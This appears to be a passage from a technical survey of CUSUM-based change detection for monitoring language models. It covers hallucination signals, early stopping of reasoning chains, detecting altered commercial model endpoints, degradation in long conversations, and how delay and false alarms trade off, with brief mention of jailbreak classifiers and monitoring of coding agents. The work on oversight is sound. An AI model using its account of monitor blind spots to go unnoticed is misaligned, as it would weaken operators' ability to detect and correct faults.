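On LLaMA-2-7B, a CUSUM on the surprise of the actual tokens did better than one on entropy, with an F1 of 0.87. This signal is less useful for text that the model writes itself. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the reason. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution for the next token, $H_t$ its entropy and $w_t$ the token that the model samples from it. Then

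$$E\big[\log p_t(w_t) + H_t \,\big|\, \text{earlier tokens}\big] = 0.$$

The difference between a token's actual and expected surprise averages zero whether or not the reasoning is sound, because the model draws the token from the same distribution that assigns its probability. A CUSUM on this difference therefore has no upward drift to detect when the reasoning goes wrong.

Entropy alone can also miss a model stuck in a loop, because the model can be almost certain of each next token, which keeps entropy close to zero. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) combines sudden rises in entropy with a second term that approaches 1 during a loop. Its detector adds up the logarithms of bets on this combined signal and resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative.

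The paper warns that false alarms must be measured empirically because of the reset and the signal's dependence on earlier tokens. The betting argument covers the reset, so the reset alone wouldn't invalidate the guarantee on the mean time to false alarm. But the argument also requires that the signal's average on healthy text, given everything before it, never exceed the assumed baseline. Estimating the baseline from examples can't ensure this.

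### When a reasoning chain becomes confident

The third study, *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), looks for a desirable change in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models often continue long after they have found the answer, so a monitor that detects when the model has become confident can stop it and save computation. A false alarm means stopping the model while it is still undecided.

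After every 128 tokens of reasoning, the monitor prompts the model for its current answer and calculates the average entropy of the answer's tokens. The entropy typically starts high and then drops sharply. Xu and colleagues used 100 sample chains to estimate the entropy's distribution before and after the drop. From these two distributions they calculated a log-likelihood ratio for each step, and they ran an ordinary CUSUM on the ratios.

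In their theoretical section, they use Lorden's criterion and note that a threshold of $\log\gamma$ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$. But they chose the actual thresholds by experiment, looking for the largest token saving that kept the original accuracy on 100 sample problems. The table shows what these thresholds would imply if the theory's assumptions held.

| Model | $I$ (nats per step) | Threshold (nats) | Guaranteed $\gamma$ (steps) | First-order delay (steps) |
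|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 35 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 | 65 | $1.7\times10^{28}$ | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 1.31 | 125 | $1.9\times10^{54}$ | 95 |

Chains in the main experiments averaged about 50 to 180 steps. A threshold of 6.9 nats would guarantee a mean of 1,000 steps before a false alarm, and the delay would be eight steps or fewer. Xu and colleagues say they chose much higher thresholds because accuracy continues to improve for about 20 steps after the entropy drops. The monitor therefore has to wait until the answer is reliable rather than detect the drop as soon as possible.

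This greatly weakens the optimality claim. Even if all the assumptions held, CUSUM would be the fastest rule only among those with an equally long mean time to false alarm, and $10^{15}$ steps is far longer than any monitor needs. Lorden's theorem also doesn't describe the best time to stop reasoning, so it doesn't support Xu and colleagues' suggestion that their method can save close to the theoretical maximum of computation.

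The steps also depend on each other, since each answer builds on the same earlier reasoning. Xu and colleagues cite a result that CUSUM-type methods remain consistent for dependent data, meaning they identify a shift correctly as the amount of data grows. Consistency doesn't guarantee the shortest detection delay or a particular mean time to false alarm.

Data from Xu and colleagues suggest that the dependence between steps is strong. In the DeepSeek model's chains on a set of competition mathematics problems, the log-likelihood ratio stayed positive after first becoming positive in 36% of chains, turned negative again at least once in 63%, and was never positive in 1%. They interpret the reversals as a return to uncertainty, but a single change with independent steps would also produce many reversals. For normal distributions with equal variances and a divergence of 0.87 nats, about a quarter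 of the steps after the change would have a negative ratio. Nearly every long chain would then show a reversal, so the 36% without one are hard to explain unless neighbouring steps are closely related.

CUSUM still worked well in practice. Across three models and three sets of mathematics and science problems, it cut the number of tokens by about 10% (the paper's headline figure is 11.1%), while accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%. DEER stops as soon as one answer looks confident enough, whereas CUSUM waits for the confidence to last. DEER cut tokens by about 9%, and accuracy fell to 59.8%. The difference was largest in the chains with reversals, where accuracy fell from 55.6% to 41.0% with DEER but only to 54.1% with CUSUM.

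The alarm shows only that the model has settled on an answer, which may be wrong. When the DeepSeek model's chains settled on a wrong answer, stopping early saved 20% of the tokens but corrected none of the answers.

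## Detecting a change in a deployed model across many outputs

When a provider replaces a model or edits its instructions, the evidence is usually spread across many answers. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring a deployed model as detecting a change across whole interactions. Itkin treats hallucination detection as a problem within a single answer.

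In Xie's account, an observation consists of the prompt with its context, the model's response, and any later feedback from the user or a software tool. A scoring function turns each observation into a number, such as a calibration error or a record of whether a human corrected the answer. The monitor estimates how the score normally behaves from a reference period and raises an alarm when later scores persistently depart from it. The operator might then audit the system, fall back on another model or suspend a feature. Xie's paper is a short discussion article and contains no experiments.

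### Telling a change in the model from a change in its users

A score can change even when the model has not. Suppose the checker in the running example flags 1% of answers to easy prompts and 11% of answers to hard ones, and 10% of prompts are hard. The overall flag rate is 2%. If new users raise the share of hard prompts to 40%, the flag rate rises to 5% with the same model. CUSUM with a threshold of 5.3 then raises an alarm after about 250 outputs on average, compared with 6,660 when the flag rate was 2%.

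Xie describes a response by its conditional distribution, given the prompt and the earlier interactions. This points to a remedy, although the paper doesn't develop one. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of prompts and $q(y\mid x)$ the distribution of responses to prompt $x$, with subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after the change. The log-likelihood ratio of one interaction splits into two parts:

$$Z = \log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} + \log\frac{q_1(y\mid x)}{q_0(y\mid x)}.$$

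The first part is evidence of a change in the users, and the second is evidence of a change in the model. A monitor meant to detect only changes in the model can accumulate the second part alone. Until the model changes, every bet on the response is fair given the prompt, whatever the prompt. A threshold of $\log\gamma$ therefore keeps the mean time to false alarm at $\gamma$ or more, by the betting argument, even if the users change completely.

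However, the operator has to know $q_0$ for every kind of prompt. In the example this means two flag rates instead of one, but real prompts aren't labeled by kind, and new users may send kinds of prompts that never occurred in the reference period. Xie also notes that the conditional distribution depends on the retrieval system and the decoding rule as well as the model's weights, so an alarm may come from a changed document collection.

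If a changed model gives worse answers, users may rephrase their questions or leave, so part of the evidence of the change appears in the prompts. A monitor that ignores prompts is protected against changes in the users, but it misses this evidence.

### Choosing prompts that reveal a change

Someone testing a model can keep the prompts fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check whether commercial providers have altered the models they sell access to. Its method, B3IT, sends very short prompts and records only the first token of each answer.

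With fixed prompts, $I$ is the divergence between the new and old responses, averaged over the chosen prompts. The tester can therefore raise $I$ by choosing prompts on which a change would have a large effect. Chauvin and colleagues look for what they call border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens of the response are almost equally likely.

Such prompts are sensitive because of the way a model selects tokens. It gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and a setting called the temperature determines how strongly it favours the token with the highest logit. With only two plausible tokens, a gap $d$ between their logits and a temperature $\tau$, the leading token has probability

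$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a small change to the model shifts the gap by 0.1. The table gives the information number for a tied prompt, where the gap grows from 0 to 0.1, and for a prompt with a clear favourite, where it narrows from 1 to 0.9.

| Temperature | Tied prompt (nats per answer) | Prompt with a clear favourite (nats per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.000045 |

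At temperature 1, the choice of prompt hardly matters, but at 0.1 the tied prompt supplies about 2,400 times as much evidence as the other. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, for very small changes, as the temperature falls to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit if the leading tokens are tied and shrinks to zero if one token leads alone.

If a change breaks a tie between two tokens at temperature zero, the model goes from choosing each half the time to always choosing the same one. Each answer then adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of evidence of the change, about eight times as much as one output in the running example.

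Exact ties turned out to be common, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to rounding and to small variations between runs on the same hardware. To find ties, they sent each candidate prompt three times and kept it if the answers differed. They found at least one border input on 102 of 131 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model), using up to 2,000 one-token prompts on each. Border inputs for one model were hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for a different model, so the tester has to search again each time the model is replaced.

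### What the tests of commercial services found

Chauvin and colleagues first tried B3IT on nine open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts, by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. They sent five prompts three times each and compared the answers with 50 earlier answers per prompt. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. B3IT reached 0.90 for \$2.20 a year, with hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that also uses only the output text reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at \$67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 on models given a single step of further training.

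In the field test, the researchers searched 93 commercial endpoints for border inputs, found them on 53, and tested those 53 once a day for 23 days. Hourly tests would have cost \$0.52 per endpoint a year, because these models were much cheaper than GPT-4.1.

Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a larger model. Two more changes involved the same DeepSeek model at two other providers. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version in the same month, so Chauvin and colleagues suspect that the other two providers did the same. The remaining five changes have no outside confirmation.

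Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days gives about 1,200 endpoint-days. Even if all seven changes without direct confirmation were false alarms, there was only about one per 170 endpoint-days. This is a rough figure from a short study, and the researchers did not set their threshold for any particular mean time to false alarm.

### A daily test or a sequential rule

B3IT runs a two-sample test each day, comparing that day's 15 answers with the reference answers. Each test starts without the evidence from the previous one, as in the batch rule that counts flags in every hundred outputs. To separate lasting changes from noise, Chauvin and colleagues also required the average distance between new and reference answers to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. A live monitor with this condition couldn't raise an alarm before the fourth day after a change.

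The limit of 0.5 also makes large changes easier to detect than small ones. If the reference answers to a prompt were split equally between two tokens, a model that always returns one of them has a distance of exactly 0.5. The average can exceed 0.5 only if some prompts produce tokens that were rare or absent before, as they would with a completely different model.

A daily test works well when a change affects every prompt. If the model has not changed, three answers to a tied prompt agree one time in four, so all five prompts give three identical answers on only one day in 1,024. A change that broke all five ties would therefore be obvious on the first day.

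If the change breaks only one of the five ties, the daily test can barely detect it, because at least one prompt gives three identical answers on 76% of healthy days. A sequential rule can accumulate evidence across days. Suppose a new gambler joins each day with one coin and divides it equally among ten bets, one for each of the two tokens on each prompt. Each bet doubles when its token appears and is lost when the other token appears. After five days, the bet on the winning token has doubled 15 times, and the gambler who joined when the tie broke has at least $2^{15}/10 \approx 3{,}280$ coins. An alarm set at 1,000 coins would come on the fifth day, with a guaranteed mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 days.

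This calculation assumes perfect ties and independent answers. In practice, the tester would have to estimate the token probabilities from the 50 reference answers, and errors in those estimates would cause more false alarms.

### Faults that affect only some requests

Fixed prompts can miss a fault in the way a product uses the model. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code complained for weeks that its quality had dropped. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026), the causes were three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, says the models were not at fault. In sessions that had been idle for over an hour, one bug made the software delete the model's earlier reasoning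 at every turn. A one-token prompt sent directly to the model would not have triggered this bug.

A monitor of real traffic could detect such a fault, but unaffected requests would dilute the signal. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first user reports came in early August and were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Chauvin and colleagues note that at the peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

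When a fault affects only some outputs, the evidence per output falls by more than the share affected suggests. If a fault raises the flag rate from 2% to 10% in 16% of outputs, the overall rate rises to only 3.3%. The information number is then 0.0035 nats per output, about 4% of the 0.0843 it would be if the fault affected every output. It falls this far because, for small changes, the divergence shrinks with the square of the change. To first order, detection therefore takes about 24 times as many outputs.

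Separate monitors for different parts of the traffic avoid this loss. If the fault lies in one group of servers, a CUSUM run only on that group's outputs receives the full 0.0843 nats per output. Ten such monitors would together raise ten times as many false alarms as one, and offsetting this lengthens the delay by about 27 outputs from the affected group. The operator must also have divided the traffic, before the fault occurs, in a way that separates the affected outputs from the rest.

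### A baseline that deteriorates by itself

Monitoring a single long conversation poses a different problem because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measures how much this harms accuracy and tests whether a monitor could detect the harm without knowing the correct answers.

The first of two experiments used 48 mathematics problems, each revealed to the model over four to nine turns. The model saw either the user's messages alone or those messages along with its own replies. Including the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout also did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

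Şenol then arranged the finished sessions into streams that switched from the version without replies to the version with them. The detectors, including CUSUM, monitored three measures that need no answer key: consistency (agreement among repeated answers), coherence (absence of contradictions between reasoning steps), and stability (similarity in wording between repeated attempts). Şenol used streams in random order to set the thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm. The best configuration detected 6.7% of switches, barely above the false alarm rate.

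The measures were a large part of the problem. Accuracy fell after the switch, but stability rose for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, and coherence also rose for GPT-4o-mini. A model that has adopted a wrong intermediate result can repeat it reliably and reason from it without contradicting itself. A CUSUM that adds up decreases in these measures then drifts downward when it should climb, whatever its threshold.

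The baseline failed in the second experiment. Şenol wrote 100-turn dialogues in which the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks a question with an exact answer at every turn. In some dialogues the questions became harder at a scheduled point, which the detectors were supposed to notice. The others stayed at the same difficulty and were meant to show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

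But accuracy fell in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even when the questions stayed easy, accuracy was between 10% and 14% from turn 21 on. When the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation, it answered 82% to 86% of the same easy questions correctly.

The conversation grows with every turn, and any wrong answers stay in it, so the model never reaches a steady state. Even at constant difficulty, the distribution of results changed from the first turn, in the calibration dialogues as well as the others, so there was no fixed pre-change distribution $f_0$, which the theory assumes. A threshold high enough to avoid alarms from the collapse would also miss most scheduled changes. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% target, and detectors on the other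 measures caught at most 11% of the changes within 33 turns.

Supplying the summary at every turn removed the collapse and gave the detectors a usable baseline, but they still did poorly. A CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. It could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the individual results, which detected 13 to 15 of 18 changes in each model. However, its threshold came from GPT-4o-mini, and with Llama-3 70B it raised a false alarm in 3 of 12 dialogues without a change.

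### Combining several conversations

A single conversation may also be too short to provide enough evidence. Şenol derived how large a fall in accuracy must be for a test on the last $W$ turns of $m$ dialogues to detect it. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and each answer is independently right or wrong, the fall must be at least

$$\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}},$$

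where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm, $\beta$ is the required chance of detection, and $z_q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For an initial accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 80\%$, the smallest detectable fall is about 24 percentage points with one dialogue and 10 with six. These figures apply to a single test. Allowing for tests at each of 67 turns raises them to 38 and 15 points.

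This limit applies only to tests on a moving average, but CUSUM's formulas lead to a similar conclusion. A 5% chance of a false alarm in 100 turns corresponds to a mean time to false alarm of about 1,950 turns. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, each turn provides 0.105 nats of evidence, and a CUSUM set up with both rates would take about 40 turns on average to detect the fall. Monitoring six dialogues in parallel would provide six times as much evidence per turn and cut the delay to about ten turns.

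Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors followed the same pattern. With one dialogue, a fall had to be about 50 points for the detectors to have an 80% chance of catching it within 33 turns. With six dialogues, it had to be 20 points, and with 18 dialogues, 10 points. In the real data, a CUSUM on the combined accuracy of six dialogues detected the scheduled changes in all three scenarios for both Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

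The combined monitor's false-alarm rate is almost unknown, because each model had only two combined streams without a change. Even if the monitor raises no alarm on either stream, the true chance of a false alarm could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The successful monitor also used accuracy, which an operator can calculate only with an answer key.

### Learning what to look for

Zhou and colleagues tested betting monitors that learn which score to use as the data arrive. One version represents each observation by an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image, and learns to separate recent observations from older ones. Another uses a language model to get key phrases, finds the topics that have become more or less common, and turns them into yes-or-no questions. An ensemble averages the wealth of the two.

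The researchers created three changes by altering how often they drew certain items from a collection. In the first stream, restaurant reviews began to mention ambiance more often. In the second, more bird photographs showed yellow bills, and in the third, more showed white crowns. Each stream had 50 observations before the change and 300 after it. Only one feature's frequency changed in each stream, so that feature contains all the evidence, and we can calculate $I$ from its frequencies. The table also gives the realised rate of a bettor that knows the right feature and uses the study's fixed stake of 0.5.

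| Feature | Frequency before and after | $I$ (nats per observation) | Realised rate at a stake of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review mentions ambiance | 52% → 88% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Bird has a yellow bill | 17% → 64% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Bird has a white crown | 30% → 95% | 0.96 | 0.28 |

With a fixed stake, the monitor therefore loses 50% to 70% of the available evidence, even before it has to learn anything. Zhou and colleagues say an adaptive stake may do better but leave it for later work.

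To check for false alarms, they ran the monitors that don't use a language model on 100 streams of reviews or photographs in which no change occurred. With only 30 calibration examples, the mean time to false alarm was consistent with the target or longer. In separate simulations, it was clearly shorter than the target only with ten calibration examples and a target of 10,000 observations. They did not run the language-model version on such streams, but argued that the same guarantee covers it because it chooses its questions using only past data.

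Zhou and colleagues plot the delays as curves and use them to rank the monitors. On the reviews, the question-based monitor was faster than all the others except a reference monitor that knew the true difference between the two sets of embeddings, and it was only slightly slower than that one. The ensemble was fastest on both sets of photographs. When a monitor raised no alarm, the researchers counted the delay up to the end of the stream, so the true delays of the slower monitors are longer than the curves show.

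One fixed monitor was slow to detect the change even though it was designed to measure the feature that changed. It scored each review by its similarity to a written description of a review about ambiance.

The fourth experiment used a real update to an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes for doctors, at the University of California, San Francisco. Each observation was the set of edits a doctor made to a draft. The researchers drew their streams from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it. All the adaptive monitors detected the update sooner than the fixed ones, and the ensemble and the embedding version were the fastest. The language model's proposed questions suggested that the new drafts contained less unnecessary material, which matched the doctors' reports.

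Edits depend on the doctor as well as the scribe. Zhou and colleagues name growing trust in automation as another possible cause of a change in such data, so the alarm alone could not have identified the update, whose date they already knew. Drawing notes at random from each period also removes any gradual adaptation by the doctors and any dependence between neighbouring notes, both of which would be present in live monitoring. The language-model version cost a median of \$13.59 per stream on these notes, and \$1.64 to \$3.42 on the reviews and photographs.

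### What developers publish about their own monitors

A short search of developers' publications and press reports found no figures for the mean time to false alarm or the average delay in detecting a change for any company's monitor of its own models. The figures it found describe decisions about single interactions.

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newest version refuses 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a lightweight probe of the model's internal activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, and that this setup uses about 1% more compute.

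A refusal rate of 0.05% means one refusal in every 2,000 exchanges on average. A refusal is a verdict on one exchange and doesn't imply that anything has changed, and some refusals are presumably correct, so 2,000 exchanges isn't a mean time to false alarm in the sense of change detection. A company could run a CUSUM on the refusals to detect a new wave of attacks or a fault in the classifier, but it would need to choose a threshold and measure how often the CUSUM raises false alarms.

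SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of each completed interaction and sends suspicious cases to people. That figure is the time needed to judge one interaction. If the agents' behaviour changed in a way that no single interaction made obvious, the detection delay would depend on how many interactions the monitor had to combine, which the report does not specify.

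## Calculating what delay and false-alarm rate a monitor can achieve

Developers may not publish the delay and false-alarm rate a monitor can achieve, but an operator can calculate them before running it. The operator needs the number of outputs per day, the rate of false alarms they will accept, and the rates at which the monitor flags outputs before and after the change.

### From one false alarm a month to a delay in seconds

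Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day and its operator accepts one false alarm a month. Xie and colleagues interpret $1/\gamma$ as the rate of false alarms when the monitor restarts after each alarm, so $\gamma$ is a month's outputs, or 30 million. The operator would need a $\gamma$ of about 285 million to keep the chance of a false alarm in any one month to 10%.

The information number comes from labelled data. Say the checker flags 10 of 500 healthy outputs and 50 of 500 outputs from a version known to be faulty. The rates are then 2% and 10%, as in the running example, so $I$ is 0.0843 nats and $D(f_0\|f_1)$ is 0.0513. The approximation for CUSUM gives the smallest possible Lorden delay:

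$$\frac{\log\gamma+\log D(f_0\|f_1)-1}{I}=\frac{17.22-2.97-1}{0.0843}\approx 157 \text{ outputs}.$$

For these flags the approximation is about one output too low, so the exact minimum is near 158. The limit formula, $\log\gamma/I$, gives 204.

A million outputs a day is 11.6 per second, so 158 outputs take 14 seconds. About 16 of them are flagged, and a healthy model would have produced three of those anyway, which leaves 13 extra flagged outputs before the alarm. The table repeats the calculation for smaller changes. (For the smallest ones it keeps some small terms that the formula above drops.)

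| Flag rate after the change | $I$ (nats per output) | $\log\gamma/I$ (outputs) | Smallest possible delay (outputs) | Elapsed time | Extra flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0843 | 204 | 158 | 14 seconds | 13 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 2,170 | 1,410 | 2 minutes | 28 |
| 2.2% | 0.000099 | 174,000 | 70,500 | 1.7 hours | 141 |
| 2.04% | 0.0000041 | 4.2 million | 950,000 | 23 hours | 380 |

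A rise from 2% to 2.2% is 40 times smaller than a rise from 2% to 10%, but it takes about 450 times as long to detect. For a small rise $\delta$ from a healthy rate $p$, the information number is roughly $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, so halving the rise makes the delay up to four times as long. The harm done before detection grows more slowly than the delay, because with a smaller rise each output after the change is less likely to be bad.

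The false-alarm target affects the delay much less than the size of the rise in the flag rate does. Going from one false alarm a month to one a year adds 2.5 nats to the threshold, which lengthens the delay by three seconds for the rise to 10% and by 36 minutes for the rise to 2.2%. To halve the 1.7-hour delay by changing only the target, the operator would have to accept about 35 false alarms a month. A better checker, whose flag rate rose to 2.3% instead of 2.2% under the same fault, would also halve it.

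A checker can miss bad outputs and flag good ones, so the number of extra flags differs from the number of extra bad outputs. If it flags 80% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones, the 13 extra flags correspond to about 16 extra bad outputs. More bad outputs go out between the alarm and someone acting on it. For the rise to 10%, a ten-minute response time would add about 560 extra flagged outputs, so a faster detection rule would hardly help.

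### How far to trust the estimate

Samples of 500 give only a rough estimate of $I$. The 95% confidence intervals for the two flag rates are about 1% to 3.6% and 7.5% to 13%. The closest rates in these intervals give an $I$ of 0.016 nats and a delay of about 730 outputs, and the furthest apart give 0.23 nats and about 60 outputs. At a million outputs a day, even the longer delay is about a minute.

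For small changes, the estimate of $I$ is useless. Two samples of 500 from the same healthy model will typically differ enough by chance to give an estimate of about 0.001 nats, ten times the true value for a rise from 2% to 2.2%. Distinguishing those two rates with reasonable confidence takes about 80,000 labelled outputs at each rate. A better approach is to choose the smallest rise worth detecting and calculate $I$ from that. For a score that isn't a log-likelihood ratio, the realised information rate replaces $I$.

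The delays in the table also assume a CUSUM designed for the change that actually happens. One designed for a rise to 10% would take about nine days to detect a rise to 2.2%, because its sum still drifts downward when the rate is 2.2%. One designed for a rise to 2.2% would detect a rise to 10% in about 90 seconds instead of 14. An operator can run both and keep the total at one false alarm a month by raising each threshold by about $\log 2$ (0.7 nats), which adds less than a second to the shorter delay and ten minutes to the longer one.

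### Checking only some of the outputs

If the checker is expensive, the operator may check a random 1% of outputs. The operator then makes only 300,000 checks a month, so a lower threshold is enough, and detecting the rise to 10% takes about 103 checked outputs instead of 158. But the service produces 10,300 outputs in that time, so the delay grows from 14 seconds to 15 minutes, and the service releases about 820 extra outputs that the checker would have flagged.

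Choosing when to check works better than checking at random. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) limits the fraction of observations that the monitor takes before the change. *Data-Efficient Quickest Outlying Sequence Detection in Sensor Networks* illustrates this measure with a monitor that skips every other sample, which gives a fraction of 0.5.

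DE-CuSum lets the sum fall below zero and then skips observations, adding a fixed amount $\mu$ to the sum for each one skipped, until the sum is back at zero. Stronger evidence that the process is healthy therefore leads to a longer pause. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) explains that the DE-CuSum sum is never above the CUSUM sum, so false alarms are no more frequent than with CUSUM at the same threshold.

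In the running example with $\mu = 0.0086$ nats, a clean output that arrives when the sum is zero lowers it to $-0.085$, so the monitor skips the next ten outputs. On a healthy model it checks about 14% of outputs. With one false alarm a month, it detects the rise to 10% in about 260 outputs, even if the change comes at the start of a pause. A monitor that checks a random 14% of outputs takes about 950 outputs. The first monitor is faster because it checks every output while the sum is positive.

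Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum is asymptotically optimal, and in their simulations it greatly outperformed random skipping. For the version with a known prior on the change time, Veeravalli and Banerjee report that halving the number of observations lengthened the delay by at most 10% with normal data and moderate false-alarm probabilities. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) adds the same kind of skipping to a generalised CUSUM for an unknown $f_1$.

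### A cheap checker in front of an expensive one

A cheap checker can read every output and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive checker. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2014) considers a closely similar setup, in which a battery-powered sensor takes every reading but sends only some of them, with a limit on the average number it sends before the change.

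The monitor treats a withheld reading as an observation. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that a reading is withheld after the change divided by the same probability before the change. A CUSUM that includes these observations is exactly optimal for a given filter, and its delay is, to first order, $\log\gamma$ divided by the information that remains after filtering. Ren and colleagues show that the best filter uses the whole budget and withholds readings whose likelihood ratios fall in a single interval.

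Suppose the data are normal, their mean moves from 0 to 1, and the sensor sends only readings above 0.84, which make up 20% of readings before the change. This preserves 0.41 of the 0.5 nats of information per reading. Sending a random 20% would preserve only 0.1 nats.

The calculation is similar with two checkers, although the expensive one also adds evidence. Suppose the cheap checker passes 10% of healthy outputs to the expensive one, and catches 90% of the outputs the expensive one would flag, both before and after the change. The final flag rate then rises from 1.8% to 9%, which gives 0.076 nats of evidence per output. The delay is about 175 outputs, compared with 158 if the expensive checker read everything and about 1,300 if it read a random 10%.

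This depends on the cheap checker passing on some of the outputs with the new fault. Otherwise, none of them reach the expensive checker and the pair can't detect the change. Sending the expensive checker a small random share of the outputs that the cheap checker doesn't pass on guards against this.

Coarse reports also lose evidence. Suppose each server reports only whether its last 100 outputs included six or more flags. Fellouris and Moustakides give a formula for such reports, under which the delay for large $\gamma$ is about 2.3 times as long as with the individual flags.

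### Watching many customers or features

Suppose 1,000 customers each receive 1,000 of the million daily outputs, and a fault affects only one customer. The overall flag rate rises from 2% to 2.008%, and a single CUSUM on all the traffic takes at least a week to detect the change.

The alternative is to run a separate CUSUM for each customer and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold, but then false alarms add up across customers. For independent streams, Tartakovsky's *Asymptotic Performance of a Multichart CUSUM Test Under False Alarm Probability Constraint* shows that the likelihood-ratio threshold should be about $TN/\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of streams and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of any false alarm within $T$ observations per stream. Monitoring $N$ streams instead of one therefore raises the log-likelihood-ratio threshold by $\log N$ nats. The paper also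 proves that this rule is asymptotically optimal when exactly one stream changes.

With 1,000 customers, each customer's CUSUM needs an extra 6.9 nats of evidence before it raises an alarm. To keep the total at one false alarm a month, each CUSUM needs a mean time to false alarm of 30 million of that customer's outputs. It then detects a rise to 10% after 158 outputs, or 3.8 hours. If the operator monitored only this customer, detection would take 76 outputs.

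If the fault affects everyone, the overall CUSUM detects it in 14 seconds, while the separate ones need more than half an hour because none of them uses the others' evidence. Fellouris and Moustakides note that waiting for the first sensor to raise an alarm is suboptimal when all the sensors change together. Running the overall CUSUM alongside the separate ones covers both cases and requires another 0.7 nats.

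Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a rule for faults that may affect any number of streams. It adds up the streams' CUSUM statistics and compares the total with one threshold. The rule is asymptotically as good as a CUSUM on all the data, but noise from unaffected streams slows detection at moderate false-alarm rates. Leaving out statistics below a minimum level reduces that noise.

Customers may also change at different times, for example if each has its own settings. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (2019) gives a rule for this case that shuts down suspect streams one by one. The rule keeps as many streams running as possible while holding the expected share of changed streams among them below a limit.

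The same arithmetic covers several features of each output, such as length, tone and refusals. A gambler who divides his coin equally among 100 features loses at most $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats, however closely the features are related. This adds little delay when the change is large. It adds about 55 outputs, or five seconds, for a change as visible as the rise to 10%, but could add more than an hour for a rise to 2.2%.

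### Too many streams to check at once

Sometimes the monitor can check only a few streams at a time. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) and *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) both study this problem. At each step, the monitor uses the data collected so far to decide whether to raise an alarm and, if not, which streams to observe next.

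Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, allow one observation at a time from $M$ independent streams, one of which changes by an unknown amount. Their rule calculates a GLR statistic for each stream and usually observes the stream with the highest one. With a probability that falls over time, it picks a stream at random instead:

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{M}{(\text{observations since the estimated change point})^{1/3}}\right\}.$$

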